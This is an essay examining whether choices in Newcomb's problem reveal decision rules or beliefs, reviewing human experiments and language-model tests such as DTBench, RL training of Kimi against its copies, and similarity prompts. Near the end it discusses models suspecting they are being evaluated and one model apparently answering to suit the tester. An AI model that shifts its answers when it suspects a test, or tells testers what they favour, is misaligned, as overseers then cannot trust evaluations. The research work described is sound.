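The word "AI" made participants more likely to one-box and increased their trust in the predictor, though they had been told nothing about its accuracy. Across the first two experiments, the word multiplied the odds of one-boxing by about 3.4.

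Nozick presumed that everybody would take both boxes if the predictor's reliability were 0.6. Yet more than 40 per cent of people took one box from a predictor whose reliability they rated, on average, only slightly above that. But 15 per cent also took one box when a random generator decided, which neither rule recommends to someone who understands the game and wants the most money. Misunderstanding or a taste for gambling may account for about a third of the one-boxing with the AI. One-boxers did report a greater willingness to take risks.

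### What an average of 62 per cent can show

With payoffs of three dollars and one dollar, an evidential agent takes one box only if the gap is above 1/3, which requires a reliability above 66.7 per cent. Naito and Shirado derive the same threshold in their supplement. The average belief was 62.1 per cent. At that reliability, one-boxing has an expected payoff of $1.86 and two-boxing $2.14, so an evidential agent takes both boxes. Many of the two-boxers in this experiment could be evidential agents with only moderate trust in the AI.

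The average estimate of the AI's accuracy doesn't show that the one-boxers violated evidential decision theory (EDT). Suppose 45 per cent of participants put the accuracy at 80 per cent and the rest put it at 47.5 per cent. The average would be 62.1 per cent, and if everyone followed EDT, 45 per cent would take one box, as in the experiment.

In that case, though, the one-boxers' estimates would be 32.5 points higher than the two-boxers'. With about 150 people in each condition, a difference that large would almost certainly have been statistically significant, but Naito and Shirado found no significant difference between the groups in either AI condition (p = 0.080 without the chat and 0.634 with it). This is stronger evidence than the average against the idea that everyone followed EDT and differed only in how far they trusted the AI. The two groups' beliefs may still have differed, because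 the tests could have missed a difference of a few points, and groups with equal averages can contain different shares of people above the threshold.

The question also asked only about the choice the participant had made. A one-boxer's answer gives the probability of a full box given one-boxing, and a two-boxer's gives the probability of an empty box given two-boxing, but the gap depends on both. A one-boxer who answers 62 may think that the AI predicts one-boxing 62 times in 100 whatever people do, which makes the gap zero. Another who gives the same answer may think that the AI would correctly predict two-boxing 90 times in 100, which makes the gap 0.52 and one-boxing the right choice for an evidential agent. For an evidential agent who answers 62, one-boxing becomes the right choice when they believe the AI would correctly predict two-boxing more than about 71 times in 100.

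The small prize rules out one explanation that the standard payoffs allow, which is that a causal agent takes one box because of a passing suspicion of influence. Even if the influence never fails, the agent needs a credence above 1/3 that it is real. If the influence works only 62 per cent of the time, the agent takes both boxes even when certain that the influence is real.

Naito and Shirado conclude that the AI moved people from causal towards evidential reasoning. They fitted a model in which each person one-boxes with probability:

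q × s(6p − 4) + (1 − q) × s(−1)

Here p is the person's estimate of the predictor's accuracy. The figures in brackets are the advantage of one-boxing in dollars, first on the evidential calculation and then on the causal one. The parameter s converts that advantage into a probability of one-boxing. The weight on evidential reasoning, q, was estimated at 0.68 when the predictor was the AI and 0.44 when it was the random generator. The model gave an 82.6 per cent probability that q was really higher for the AI, which the researchers accept is not decisive.

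Even a decisive result would not have shown which rule people used to choose. The formula would be the same if everyone followed CDT and q were the share of people who believed that their choice influenced the prediction with reliability p. The purely causal model that Naito and Shirado tested for comparison assumes that nobody has this belief, so it predicts the same rate of one-boxing with the AI as with the random generator and could not have fitted the data well.

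### Participants' reasons

The reasons people gave suggest that some did believe in an influence. In another of Naito and Shirado's experiments, 303 participants read stories from everyday life. In one, a company has predicted whether they would go to interviews elsewhere and has then decided whether to offer them a job. They must now choose whether to accept another interview. Across three such stories, people made the choice that corresponds to one-boxing in 26.7 per cent of cases with an AI predictor, 36.6 per cent with a human expert and 10.6 per cent with no predictor.

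One participant declined the other interview so as not to "jeopardize getting an offer". Another, in a story about freelance work, wrote that "the AI will screen me out if I try to apply to both". Both stories stated that the decision was final. These quotations are selected examples, and people often speak loosely about causes, but they are the most direct sign in any of the experiments that some one-boxers thought they could still affect the outcome.

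A third participant accepted a coupon for extra mobile data, reasoning that the AI had already settled the matter. This is the standard argument for two-boxing, and it came from someone who accepted the AI's authority.

Some one-boxers in the game with boxes fit neither rule. They said they had tried to do the opposite of what the AI would predict. But if the AI had predicted two-boxing, the second box would be empty, and anyone who took only that box would get nothing. Anyone who classified these players as evidential agents, or as causal agents who believed their choice had an influence, would be wrong about both their beliefs and their reasoning.

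### Five rounds with the same AI

Naito and Shirado also had 201 people play five rounds and see the AI's prediction after each. For about half of them, the AI always predicted two-boxing, so the second box was always empty. One-boxing in this group fell to 30.6 per cent by the last round, while the group's estimates of the AI's accuracy rose by about one point a round.

An evidential agent that only came to trust the AI more would be more inclined to take one box. But these players could also learn that the AI made the same prediction every time, which gives an evidential agent, like Cassandra's philosophy student, a reason to take both boxes. Under either rule, we would expect one-boxing to fall among people who noticed the pattern, and it did fall. The 30.6 per cent who still took one box either missed the pattern, expected it to change, or chose on some other basis.

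### Predicting choices from mouse movements

The predictors in these experiments were not real, but Tabatabaeian, Pilkington and Dale (2015), in *Real-world implementation of Newcomb's thought experiment, using mouse-tracking techniques*, show that a real one is possible. They recorded how people moved a computer mouse while reading about the task and while deciding, and from these movements predicted each choice before it was made, with 73 per cent accuracy.

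If the method were equally accurate for both choices, the gap would be 0.46, enough for an evidential agent to take one box in any of the experiments above. But as Levi showed, good overall accuracy doesn't guarantee equal accuracy for both choices. Tabatabaeian and colleagues also found signs of indecision in the mouse movements, as if participants were drawn to both options. Such movements might come from someone torn between two rules, or from someone with one rule who couldn't decide what to believe about the predictor.

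### Which beliefs could explain the choices

The experiments differ in how well they support the two main ways in which a belief can stand in for a rule.

| Experiment | Two-boxers as evidential agents that doubt the predictor | One-boxers as causal agents that believe in influence |
|---|---|---|
| Imaginary MIT program | Weakened, since they would need to be 89% sure that choice and contents were unrelated | Untested, and would take a credence of about 11% |
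| Game show, first version | Untested, though most two-boxers preferred the news that a doubter would | Untested, and would take a credence of only 0.1% |
| Game show, second version | Some support from the news that two-boxers preferred | Some support from the fall in one-boxing, if the added sentence caused it |
| AI with prizes of $3 and $1 | Supported by average estimates below the threshold | Weakened for slight suspicions, untested for strong beliefs |
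| Mouse movements | Untested | Untested |

No experiment asked participants whether they might be the predictor's simulation. The game show is the most relevant case, because its machine has been right two million times in a row, and Neal thinks such a predictor would have to simulate people. The second version adds a sentence about collecting information beforehand, which makes backward causation less likely but is consistent with simulation. A causal agent that had considered that it might be the simulation would have refused the $1,000 in both versions.

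## What tests of language models show about belief and choice

An experimenter can ask a language model the same question a thousand times, read the reasoning it writes before answering, and retrain it to see what changes. These methods could reveal more about beliefs than the experiments on people did, but most tests record only which option the model chooses or which theory it endorses.

### DTBench

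The main benchmark, DTBench, contains 537 multiple-choice questions about Newcomb-like problems, in which an agent's decision is evidence of what similar agents, such as copies of it, will do. It derives from a dataset that Caspar Oesterheld and co-authors released in 2024. According to the research group Epoch AI, 407 of the questions test capability and have correct answers, while the other 130 measure attitudes, such as whether a model recommends one-boxing. Random guessing would score 40 per cent on the capability questions. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, got 98 per cent of them right.

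A capability question may ask what EDT or CDT would recommend in a given story. The question stipulates the agent's beliefs, so a model can work out the correct answer from the story and the theory without believing either. An attitude question may ask what the model itself would do in the same story. Its answer then depends partly on whether it accepts that it faces the predictor or exact copy described, which the score doesn't measure.

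Other attitude questions have no boxes or payoffs. In one, the model reads that one-boxing was about nine times as popular as two-boxing in a 2013 survey of users of the internet forum LessWrong, and is asked whether it agrees more with EDT or with CDT. The answer depends on how much weight the model gives to those users' opinions.

Emery Cooper, who validated the benchmark's questions, reviewed the ones on which Claude Opus 4.7 did not fully side with EDT. Cooper set aside 16 as "confounded" because a model could give the "CDT" answer to them without agreeing with CDT. In one, an AI assistant notices that a program will make an agent behave more as CDT prescribes, and the question is whether the assistant must warn the programmer. Opus 4.7 said no all four times, which counts as the CDT answer. One of the remaining 17 questions resembles the smoking case, and Cooper thinks an evidential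 agent would do the equivalent of smoking there because of the tickle defence. So which answer counts as the "EDT answer" can depend on what the agent is assumed to know about its own motives.

The benchmark's developers found that more capable models tended to favour EDT over CDT more strongly. The correlation between a model's capability score and this preference was about 0.8 overall and 0.97 among Anthropic's models alone. This may be because more capable models are more likely to follow EDT, but it may also be because they more readily believe that a predictor could foresee their choices.

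Weaker models may favour EDT because they don't understand CDT. *Lielo valodas modeļu lēmumu teorētiskā uzvedība Ņūkomba tipa problēmās*, a University of Latvia thesis, put 64 problems to 15 models. On average, the models supported EDT 84 per cent of the time, but they answered only 48.7 per cent of the questions about CDT correctly, compared with 93.8 per cent of those about EDT. If a model can't work out what CDT recommends, its support for EDT doesn't show that it has rejected CDT. This explanation doesn't fit Fable 5, which makes almost no mistakes on DTBench.

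### When the million became 1,001 dollars

In an informal test in early 2026, seven models all said they would take one box in the standard problem. The tester then asked whether they would change their answer if the opaque box could hold only 1,001 dollars. For an evidential agent, this change raises the predictor reliability needed for one-boxing from 50.05 per cent to about 99.95 per cent (1/2 + 1,000/2,002).

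Two models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, switched to two boxes. DeepSeek assumed that the predictor was right 99 per cent of the time, which makes one-boxing worth about 991 dollars and two-boxing about 1,010. Claude Opus 4.5 kept to one box, reasoning that with a reliable predictor it would get 1,001 dollars instead of 1,000. That is correct if the predictor never fails. Since the tester's question gave no figure for reliability, Claude and DeepSeek may follow the same rule but have assumed different levels of reliability.

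Grok 4 calculated almost the same values as DeepSeek but still chose one box. At a reliability of 0.99, EDT, CDT and FDT all recommend two boxes. Even a causal agent that was certain of its influence would take both, because the probability gap would be 0.98 and one-boxing requires more than 0.999. The tester thought Grok's choice made it more principled, but Grok may have relied on a belief that it left out of its calculation, or it may have stuck to its earlier answer.

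When the tester also asked about the smoking gene, six of the seven models answered that they would smoke, and the other declined to answer. The tester thought that one-boxing and smoking together looked most like FDT. But an evidential agent that accepts the tickle defence can give the same two answers, and so can a causal agent that thinks its choice affects the prediction but not its genes. The tester asked each model only a few times, and warned that the word "personal" in the questions may have affected the answers.

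### Whether a model thinks it can be predicted

One reader of the test suggested that models one-box because they know they can be predicted, since a model that runs without randomness always gives the same output for the same input. That belief gives an evidential agent reason to trust the predictor, and a causal agent reason to suspect that it is itself the predictor's simulation. Either could therefore one-box, so if the reader is right, models' one-boxing is weak evidence of which rule they follow.

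The tester replied that nearly all models run with some randomness, so two copies can give different answers. How much this matters depends on what the model believes about itself. Suppose the predictor runs one copy and fills the box if the copy one-boxes, and each run independently one-boxes with the same probability p. The model learns about the copy from its own choice only if it is unsure of p, because one-boxing then suggests that p is high.

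*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas*, from August 2026, derives a general rule for such cases. If m is the model's average estimate of p, the probability gap is:

g = Var(p) / (m(1 − m))

Here Var(p) is the variance of the model's estimate, a measure of its uncertainty. The table gives the choices of an evidential agent whose average estimate is 1/2.

| What the agent believes about p | Gap | Hidden prize of 1,000,000 | Hidden prize of 1,001 |
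|---|---|---|---|
| It is exactly 1/2 | 0 | Both boxes | Both boxes |
| Every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely | 1/3 | One box | Both boxes |
| It is either 0 or 1, at even odds | 1 | One box | One box |

All three agents follow EDT and know exactly how the predictor works. They differ only in how well they think they know their own habits. Introspection may not reveal these habits, since most people couldn't say how often they play paper in rock-paper-scissors.

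### Training a model against copies of itself

The same study trained Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, to change how it chooses. The researchers wrote 32 prompts, each describing a prisoner's dilemma against another instance of the same model reading the same prompt. In the basic version, both players get one point if both cooperate and nothing if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets two points and the cooperator loses one.

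The researchers used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce outputs that score well. The model answered each prompt 16 times, and they scored each answer by its average payoff against the other 15. Training then strengthened the answers that beat the group's average. If the model cooperates 90 per cent of the time, a cooperating answer scores about 0.8 and a defecting one about 1.8. Defecting scores higher however often the model cooperates, so training pushes the model towards defecting, even though this lowers every answer's payoff. The researchers stopped after 70 steps, when training had converged.

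They then asked the model 1,000 times which decision theory is correct. It was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as before training. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, while 2 moved the other way. The net shift was about 32 per cent of the answers that had agreed only with EDT. The training prompts never mentioned decision theory, so the model had generalized from defecting in small games to endorsing a theory. The researchers caution that they designed the training to produce the effect cheaply and don't know how large it would be in training commercial models.

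### Did the rule change, or the belief?

The scores can't show this, because they depended only on whether the model cooperated. Training would have strengthened the reasoning "my copy may choose differently, so I should defect" as readily as "my choice doesn't affect my copy, so I should defect".

An evidential agent could have defected without much doubt that the copy would make the same choice. If r is the probability that it does, cooperating earns an expected 2r − 1 points and defecting earns 2(1 − r), so the agent cooperates only if r is above 0.75. In half of the prompts, a lone defector got 10 points instead of 2, which raises the threshold to about 0.917. Four of those prompts also included a statement that the copy's choice was not necessarily the same as the model's.

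Training might also have taught the model exactly how often it defects. An evidential agent that knows this has a gap of zero, so it defects even if it remains certain that both copies are equally likely to cooperate.

The researchers published the model's reasoning about one prompt at three stages of training. In the prompt, copies of the model run two market stalls, and each must hold its prices or slash them. At the first step, the model noticed that slashing pays more whatever the other stall does, but it concluded that the copy would match its choice and held its prices. At step 35 it again chose to hold. At step 70 it still wrote that the copy would reason identically, but inferred that both would slash. The model apparently still believed that copies reason alike, but it no longer treated this as a reason to cooperate.

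This looks like a change from an evidential rule to a causal one, but a causal agent that stopped believing it could influence the other player could have reasoned the same way. The model's reasoning at the first step was not clearly evidential. It wrote "I choose for both of us by choosing my own action", which sounds like a belief in influence, although it also wrote that the two outputs would be generated independently. At step 70 it considered holding its price "Only if I think my choice can influence the other player", and rejected this because the choices were simultaneous.

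The final transcript also doesn't show what the model thought its copy would do if the model held its own price. An evidential agent needs the probability that the copy holds given each choice the agent could make, and a forecast that both copies will slash doesn't provide those probabilities. The model never stated them at step 70. It worked out its best reply to each move the copy might make, as a causal agent would.

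The benchmark results suggest that the change wasn't only about copies. Of the 24 answers that changed to CDT, 3 were about prisoner's dilemmas against copies, 7 involved a predictor, 8 involved several parties, 3 were about a stag hunt (a game in which players do best by cooperating but risk failing alone), and 3 were abstract. If the model only doubted that its copies would match its choices, it would have no reason to call CDT the correct theory. Losing its belief in influence generally wouldn't give it a reason either, because an agent that follows CDT endorses the theory whatever it believes about influence.

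However, the model may have learned only to associate defection with CDT, not to apply CDT everywhere. After training, it said that cooperating in such a dilemma was irrational in 18 of 20 answers, up from none. But when the researchers asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in the same dilemma, it said no in all 20 answers, as it had before training. In its reasoning, it came to agree with the forum that cooperation is rational. If the model had learned to apply CDT everywhere, mentioning a forum should not have changed its judgement of the same act.

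A learning process can also produce CDT-like behaviour without any belief about causes. The study cites a 2021 proof by Bell and colleagues about agents that learn the value of each action by trial and error, when rewards depend on both the action and the agent's general policy. If such agents explore enough, they can settle only on behaviour characteristic of CDT. Kimi's training has a similar bias, since it rewards whichever answer does better when the other copies' behaviour is held fixed. The model's written reasons for defecting may have emerged alongside the behaviour rather than caused it.

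### Telling models how similar they are

Changing what a prompt says about the other player tests belief more directly than retraining does. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine models that another agent's decision-making was a certain percentage similar to theirs, then had them play a prisoner's dilemma. Each player got 2 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, that player got 3 points and the other got none.

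When the prompt did not mention similarity, all the models except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. Six models defected at 0 per cent similarity, cooperated more as similarity rose, and cooperated fully once it reached somewhere between 60 and 80 per cent. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80 per cent similarity, where it did so 70 per cent of the time, but went back to defecting at higher levels. With only 10 answers per setting, small differences between models mean little.

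Some models worked out how high the similarity had to be for cooperation to be better. They assumed that the other agent would copy their choice with a probability equal to the similarity, s, and otherwise defect. Cooperating is then worth 2s and defecting 1, so cooperating is better when s is above 50 per cent. When the researchers raised the benefit of cooperation so that this threshold fell to 20 or 10 per cent, three of the five models they tested cooperated almost always once similarity reached 10 to 30 per cent. As with the visible sum in Newcomb's problem, these switching points measure only how strongly a model connects its choice with the other agent's, not whether it treats the connection as evidence or as influence.

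The threshold also depends on what a model takes "similar" to mean. In a few answers, models assumed that an agent that didn't copy their choice would do the opposite. Cooperating is then still worth 2s, but defecting is worth 3 − 2s, so the threshold is 75 per cent. Two evidential agents given the same figure of 60 per cent could therefore choose differently. An earlier version of the prompt said only that the model was "X% similar to your opponent", and Kundu and colleagues found that models read this in at least three ways: as a general resemblance, as the chance that the two answers were correlated, or as the chance that both came from the same distribution.

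At 100 per cent similarity there is less room for such misunderstandings. In a published example, GPT-5.4 mini accepted that both players reasoned in the same way and concluded that both would defect, much as Kimi did after training. Before that training, Kimi cooperated at this level. These choices are better evidence of a difference in rules than choices at 60 per cent, because the prompt gives both models the same strong assurance. But this evidence still depends on each model taking the assurance to cover choices it hasn't made, and the researchers didn't ask each model how likely the other agent was to cooperate given each choice it could make.

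Other results suggest that the choices didn't come from stable beliefs. When the prompt gave the same information as a percentage of difference, Gemma 4 stopped cooperating unless the difference was zero. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude responded even to similarity scores that came from random die rolls or coin tosses. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma mostly ignored random scores, but they cooperated about 25 and 67 per cent of the time, respectively, when the score was 100 per cent. Random scores aren't evidence of how another agent will choose, so EDT alone wouldn't explain the cooperation.

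The researchers also had models use samples of answers and reasoning to score how similar they were to each other. The models didn't know the scores would later be used in a game, so this measured their beliefs separately from the choices those beliefs might explain. They gave high scores even on a difficult knowledge test where their actual answers often differed. The scores depended more on which model was judging than on which model it judged. A model's stated belief about similarity may therefore be a poor guide to how often another agent will make the same choice.

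### Looking for beliefs apart from choices

A model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, might reveal a belief that doesn't appear in its answers. When assessing Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic used pairs of contrasting texts to find features, which are patterns of activation that correspond to concepts such as deception or awareness of being evaluated. It then monitored training transcripts for those features. Applying this method to Newcomb's problem would require pairs of texts that differ only in whether the choice influences the prediction. Even a good feature would show only that the model was representing the idea of influence, which it also does when it rejects that idea. At the standard payoffs, the method would have to distinguish a credence of 0.002 in influence from a credence of zero.

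Researchers can also try to implant a belief by training a model on synthetic documents, which are invented texts that treat a claim as fact. For example, they could train one copy of a model on articles in which the predictor relies on old records, and another copy on articles in which the predictor watches the choice as it happens. The documents would have to leave out what people in the game chose, or the model might imitate those choices. In the Kimi study, training that rewarded only defection also changed which theory the model endorsed, so training meant to implant a belief about predictors could also change the model's rule for choosing.

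A model may also suspect that there are no boxes and that someone is testing it. Anthropic investigated such evaluation awareness in its safety assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. The Kimi study published five full transcripts of the model's reasoning, four of which include remarks about being tested or about what the question was designed to elicit. In response to the market-stall prompt at the first step, Kimi wrote that puzzles like this are often designed to elicit cooperation, and counted that in favour of holding its price. The transcript from step 70 contains no such remark. Five transcripts are far too few to estimate how often the model suspects a test, and it may suspect one without writing that down.

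A model may one-box to give the answer it thinks the tester favours, whatever it believes about the predictor. In another informal test, one of Anthropic's Fable models took both boxes by default but only one when the prompt told it to ignore the consensus among philosophers. The instruction gave it no new information about the predictor or the boxes, so its first answer may have reflected what it thought philosophers would say rather than its own rule for choosing.

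## Which evidence about beliefs would identify the rule

The experiments on people and language models each left out at least one belief that could have explained the choice. To work out what an evidential agent and a causal agent would do in a player's place, an observer needs to know five things besides which boxes the player takes:

1. whether the player accepts the set-up, including that somebody will really pay out the money
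2. the player's evidential gap, P(full | one-boxing) − P(full | two-boxing)
3. the player's causal gap, P(full if one-boxing) − P(full if two-boxing)
4. the player's credence, w, that they are the predictor's simulation
5. how much the player would care, as the simulation, about each dollar the real person receives, written k

Both gaps assume that the player is the real person. An evidential agent then takes one box whenever its evidential gap is above T/M, and the chance of being a simulation only adds to its reasons. If a simulation's choice would settle the prediction, a causal agent takes one box when:

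(1 − w)(causal gap × M − T) + wkM > 0

The table applies both conditions at the standard payoffs.

| What the agent believes | Evidential gap | Causal gap | w | k | Evidential agent | Causal agent | Do the rules part? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The textbook story, r = 0.99 | 0.98 | 0 | 0 | – | One box | Both boxes | Yes |
| The predictor is guessing | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | Both boxes | Both boxes | No |
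| The predictor is good, but the agent has worked out the prediction | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | Both boxes | Both boxes | No |
| 1 chance in 2,000 that the choice fixes the contents | 0.98 | 0.0005 | 0 | – | One box | Both boxes | Yes |
| Even odds that the choice fixes the contents | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0 | – | One box | One box | No |
| Even odds of being a simulation that wants the real person to be rich | 0.98 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | One box | One box | No |
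| Even odds of being a simulation that doesn't care | 0.98 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | One box | Both boxes | Yes |
| A perverse host and a trapdoor | −0.2 | 0.25 | 0 | – | Both boxes | One box | Yes, in reverse |
| Nobody will pay | – | – | – | – | No prediction | No prediction | No |

The row with the trapdoor is an invented case. The predictor is right about 80 per cent of one-boxers and 80 per cent of two-boxers, but the host puts the million in the box only if the predictor expects the person to take both. Opening the other box triggers a trapdoor half the time, and the million is lost. Two-boxers therefore get the million 40 per cent of the time and one-boxers 20 per cent, so an evidential agent takes both boxes. A causal agent that thinks the box was equally likely to start full or empty expects a 50 per cent chance of the million from taking one box and 25 per cent from taking both, so it takes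 one. Someone who takes one box in the standard game and both in this one can't simply have a habit of taking one box.

### Paying for accurate reports

The obvious way to learn the evidential gap is to ask, and to pay for accuracy. A proper scoring rule is a payment scheme under which people expect to earn most by stating their actual credence. The best known comes from the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950 for weather forecasts. Suppose a player earns one dollar minus the square of their error, counting a full box as 1 and an empty one as 0. A player whose credence in a full box is 0.7 expects:

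- 79 cents from reporting 0.7, since 1 − (0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7²) = 0.79
- 75 cents from reporting 0.9, since 1 − (0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9²) = 0.75

Reporting 0.5 also brings 75 cents. Scoring has an advantage over offering bets, because an offer can change the belief it is meant to measure. *Why Betting Odds and Credences Come Apart* points out that once a rich bookmaker has offered someone a bet, that person may already have reason to revise their credence. For example, a host who offers generous odds on a full box is hinting that it is empty.

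To measure the evidential gap, the experimenter asks the player before the choice for the probability of a full box given one-boxing and given two-boxing, and later scores only the answer for the option the player chose. A causal agent that trusts the predictor also does best by reporting 0.99 and 0.01. Its report affects neither its later choice nor the box, and each answer is scored only if the agent makes the matching choice, so it does best to report the probability conditional on that choice.

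However, the order matters. If the player reports a credence and takes the boxes in a single act, a causal agent evaluates the two together, using its overall credence that the box is full. If that credence is 0.5, its best option is to report 0.5 and take both boxes, although it would have reported 0.01 earlier. An evidential agent reports 0.01 both times. The difference shrinks as the causal agent becomes certain of taking both boxes, because its overall credence then falls to 0.01 too.

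Scoring gives players little incentive to report accurate beliefs about the choice they don't expect to make. If someone thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that they will one-box, an error of 0.5 in the probability they report conditional on one-boxing costs them a quarter of a cent on average. They may also have given that probability little thought, especially if they follow CDT, which never uses the evidential gap. Yet an observer needs to know a two-boxer's evidential gap to rule out an evidential agent that doubts the predictor.

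### Whether people can predict what they are deciding

Scoring a player's report about one-boxing only if they one-box assumes that they give one-boxing some probability. But Spohn and Levi (whose slogan is "deliberation crowds out prediction") argue that people shouldn't assign probabilities to the options they are choosing between.

Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, explains their main argument with betting rates. Suppose a bet pays 200 dollars if it wins, and someone is equally willing to buy or sell it for 90. Their betting rate is 90/200, or 0.45, and normally their credence that the bet will win is also 0.45. But a bet on one's own action is also a reason to perform it. Suppose a profit of more than 4 dollars would make an action the best one available. The person will then pay 10 dollars for a bet on that action that returns 15, but won't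 pay 4 dollars for one that returns 6. The ratio of price to payment is the same for both bets, so no single betting rate describes this person.

Levi adds that someone who prefers option a to option b can buy a bet on a and do a as a package, so they should be willing to pay any price up to the bet's full payoff. Their betting rate is then 1. If betting rates are credences, they are certain that they will do a, so b is no longer a real option and a theory of rational choice has nothing left to rule out.

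Rabinowicz replies that being ready to do two things together doesn't mean being ready to do either alone. A driver stuck behind a slow vehicle may be willing to swerve and accelerate, but not to accelerate if they might fail to swerve. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, answers that a person who is deliberating controls both actions, and that a person who doubts whether they will perform one of them lacks that control. But he also says that he never thought credences about one's current options incoherent, only useless for deciding, and that a betting rate on such an option doesn't reveal a degree of belief. Rabinowicz agrees about the betting rate and concludes that a person's credences and betting rates can differ. On either view, an experimenter couldn't use a bet offered while a player is choosing to infer how likely the player thinks they are to one-box.

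Rabinowicz suggests asking people to commit to a price for a bet without any idea whether they will have to buy or sell it. The commitment then gives them no motive to act either way. But he admits people usually have some idea which it will be. Asking early is more practical, since Levi allows people to predict choices they will make later.

Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, rejects the whole thesis, partly because gaps in a person's credences would spread. In an example of his that Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, quote, a man is choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq, and his wife will worry only if he goes to Iraq. If he has no credence about where he will go, he can have none about whether she will worry. The same happens with the boxes. An agent that puts the predictor's reliability at 0.99 and the overall chance of a full box at 0.696 has thereby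 fixed its credence about its own choice:

P(one-boxing) = (0.696 − 0.01) / (0.99 − 0.01) = 0.7

If Levi is right, a deliberating agent can't have the figure 0.696 either. Both rules would still give an answer in the standard problem. An evidential agent uses only 0.99 and 0.01, which Rabinowicz thinks it can have without any credence about its own act. A causal agent takes both boxes whatever the overall chance that the box is full.

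Levi concludes that Newcomb's problem isn't a proper decision problem. As he reads the story, it gives the probability of each choice given the prediction. Deriving the probability of each prediction given the choice also requires an unconditional probability for each prediction, and that implies a probability for each choice. The objection doesn't affect Neal's version, which states the predictor's reliability given the choice.

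In some other problems, a causal agent needs credences about its own acts. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, discusses Andy Egan's case of someone deciding whether to shoot a king. Killing him is worth 10, shooting and missing −10, and refraining 0. Thirty per cent of people in this position have a brain lesion that makes them more likely to shoot but also makes them miss. At first, shooting is worth 10 − 20 × 0.3 = 4. But shooting is evidence of the lesion and raises its probability to 0.75, which makes shooting worth −5. Joyce argues that a causal agent should take account of its own inclinations before acting, and that it ends up indifferent, with the lesion's probability at 0.5. This complication doesn't arise in Newcomb's problem, because two-boxing is better whatever the box contains.

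Liu and Price think the dispute is partly about the word "credence". They compare a deliberating person to an airport arrivals board whose flaps are still turning. The old arrival time may be on record somewhere, but nobody should rely on it.

Another reason to ask early is that a player standing in front of the boxes may reject an outsider's estimate of how predictable they are, without doubting the predictor's record. Vavova, in *Deliberation and prediction*, compares someone who has kept 30 per cent of their exercise resolutions with a fit runner who has a 30 per cent chance in a marathon's entry lottery. A bookmaker would offer the same odds on each of them running, but the first person would be mistaken to treat giving up as something that merely happens to them. Joyce (2007), in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, goes further, arguing that deliberating agents are free to believe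 what they want about their own actions because such beliefs are so closely tied to what causes the actions.

### If a coin had decided

A large evidential gap doesn't show whether a player believes in influence, but the player's answer to one question does. Suppose the predictor has prepared the boxes, and a stranger then tosses a coin whose result the predictor could not have foreseen. On heads the player gets only the opaque box, and on tails the player gets both. Is the opaque box more likely to be full on heads than on tails?

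MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, describe an experiment of this kind as the way to obtain the probabilities a causal agent needs. The agent finds others similar to itself, assigns their acts at random, and records what they receive. The assignment has to come from outside the system, or the predictor might foresee it and fill the boxes accordingly.

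A player's choice is normally evidence about their character, which also shaped the prediction. The coin has nothing to do with their character, so if the box is still more likely to be full on heads, the taking itself must cause the difference. A player with textbook beliefs gives the same probability for heads and tails. The earlier causal agent, which gave even odds that its choice fixes the contents, answers 0.745 for heads and 0.255 for tails, and the difference, 0.49, is its causal gap. Evidential and causal agents with the same beliefs answer alike, so the observer can interpret the answers without assuming a rule. An experimenter could also pay players for accurate forecasts by letting a coin replace the player's choice in one game out of twenty and scoring the forecasts for those games.

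Some causal agents who take one box would still go undetected. A player may accept Spohn's view that an earlier decision causes both the prediction and the act. This player answers that the coin makes no difference, because it bypasses the decision, but still takes one box on causal grounds. The observer could then ask whether the box would be fuller if a coin had settled, before the examination, how the player was going to decide. Nearly everyone who trusts the predictor should say yes, so the observer also has to ask whether the player thinks this earlier decision is still theirs to make.

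The coin question doesn't measure w either. A player can be sure that a coin tossed in the real room doesn't affect the box and still suspect that they are in the simulated room.

### Changing one belief at a time

If someone takes one box because they believe their choice can influence what is in the other, removing that belief should change the choice. Suppose a one-boxer watches a clerk collect a questionnaire and look up the answers in a table. The clerk then fills the box out of the player's sight and hands it to a witness. The player's causal gap should fall close to zero while the evidential gap stays large. A player who now switches to two boxes was probably a causal agent who had suspected some influence, while one who still takes one box probably was not.

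The demonstration must not reveal what the table predicts for people like the player, or evidential agents will switch as well, like Cassandra's philosophy student. Neal alters her story to show how much a small difference in her beliefs about herself can matter. In the new version, she has just arrived from a career in military intelligence and hasn't heard what philosophers think about the boxes. If she regards herself as a typical student, her choice is still evidence of what such students do, and therefore of the prediction. If she thinks her background sets her apart, her gap shrinks. An experimenter would have to measure both gaps again after the demonstration.

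The opposite test raises only the predictor's reliability. With 500,000 dollars in the transparent box, an evidential agent that accepts the stated figures takes both boxes at a reliability of 0.6 and one box at 0.99, because the gap between its probability that the opaque box is full given one-boxing and given two-boxing rises from 0.2 to 0.98. A causal agent that denies any influence takes both boxes each time. A causal agent that believes in influence also switches if its credence in that influence is above about 0.51, and the predictor's improved record might raise that credence. But if the player's answers about the coin imply no influence at either reliability, a switch from two boxes to one is good evidence that the player doesn't follow textbook CDT.

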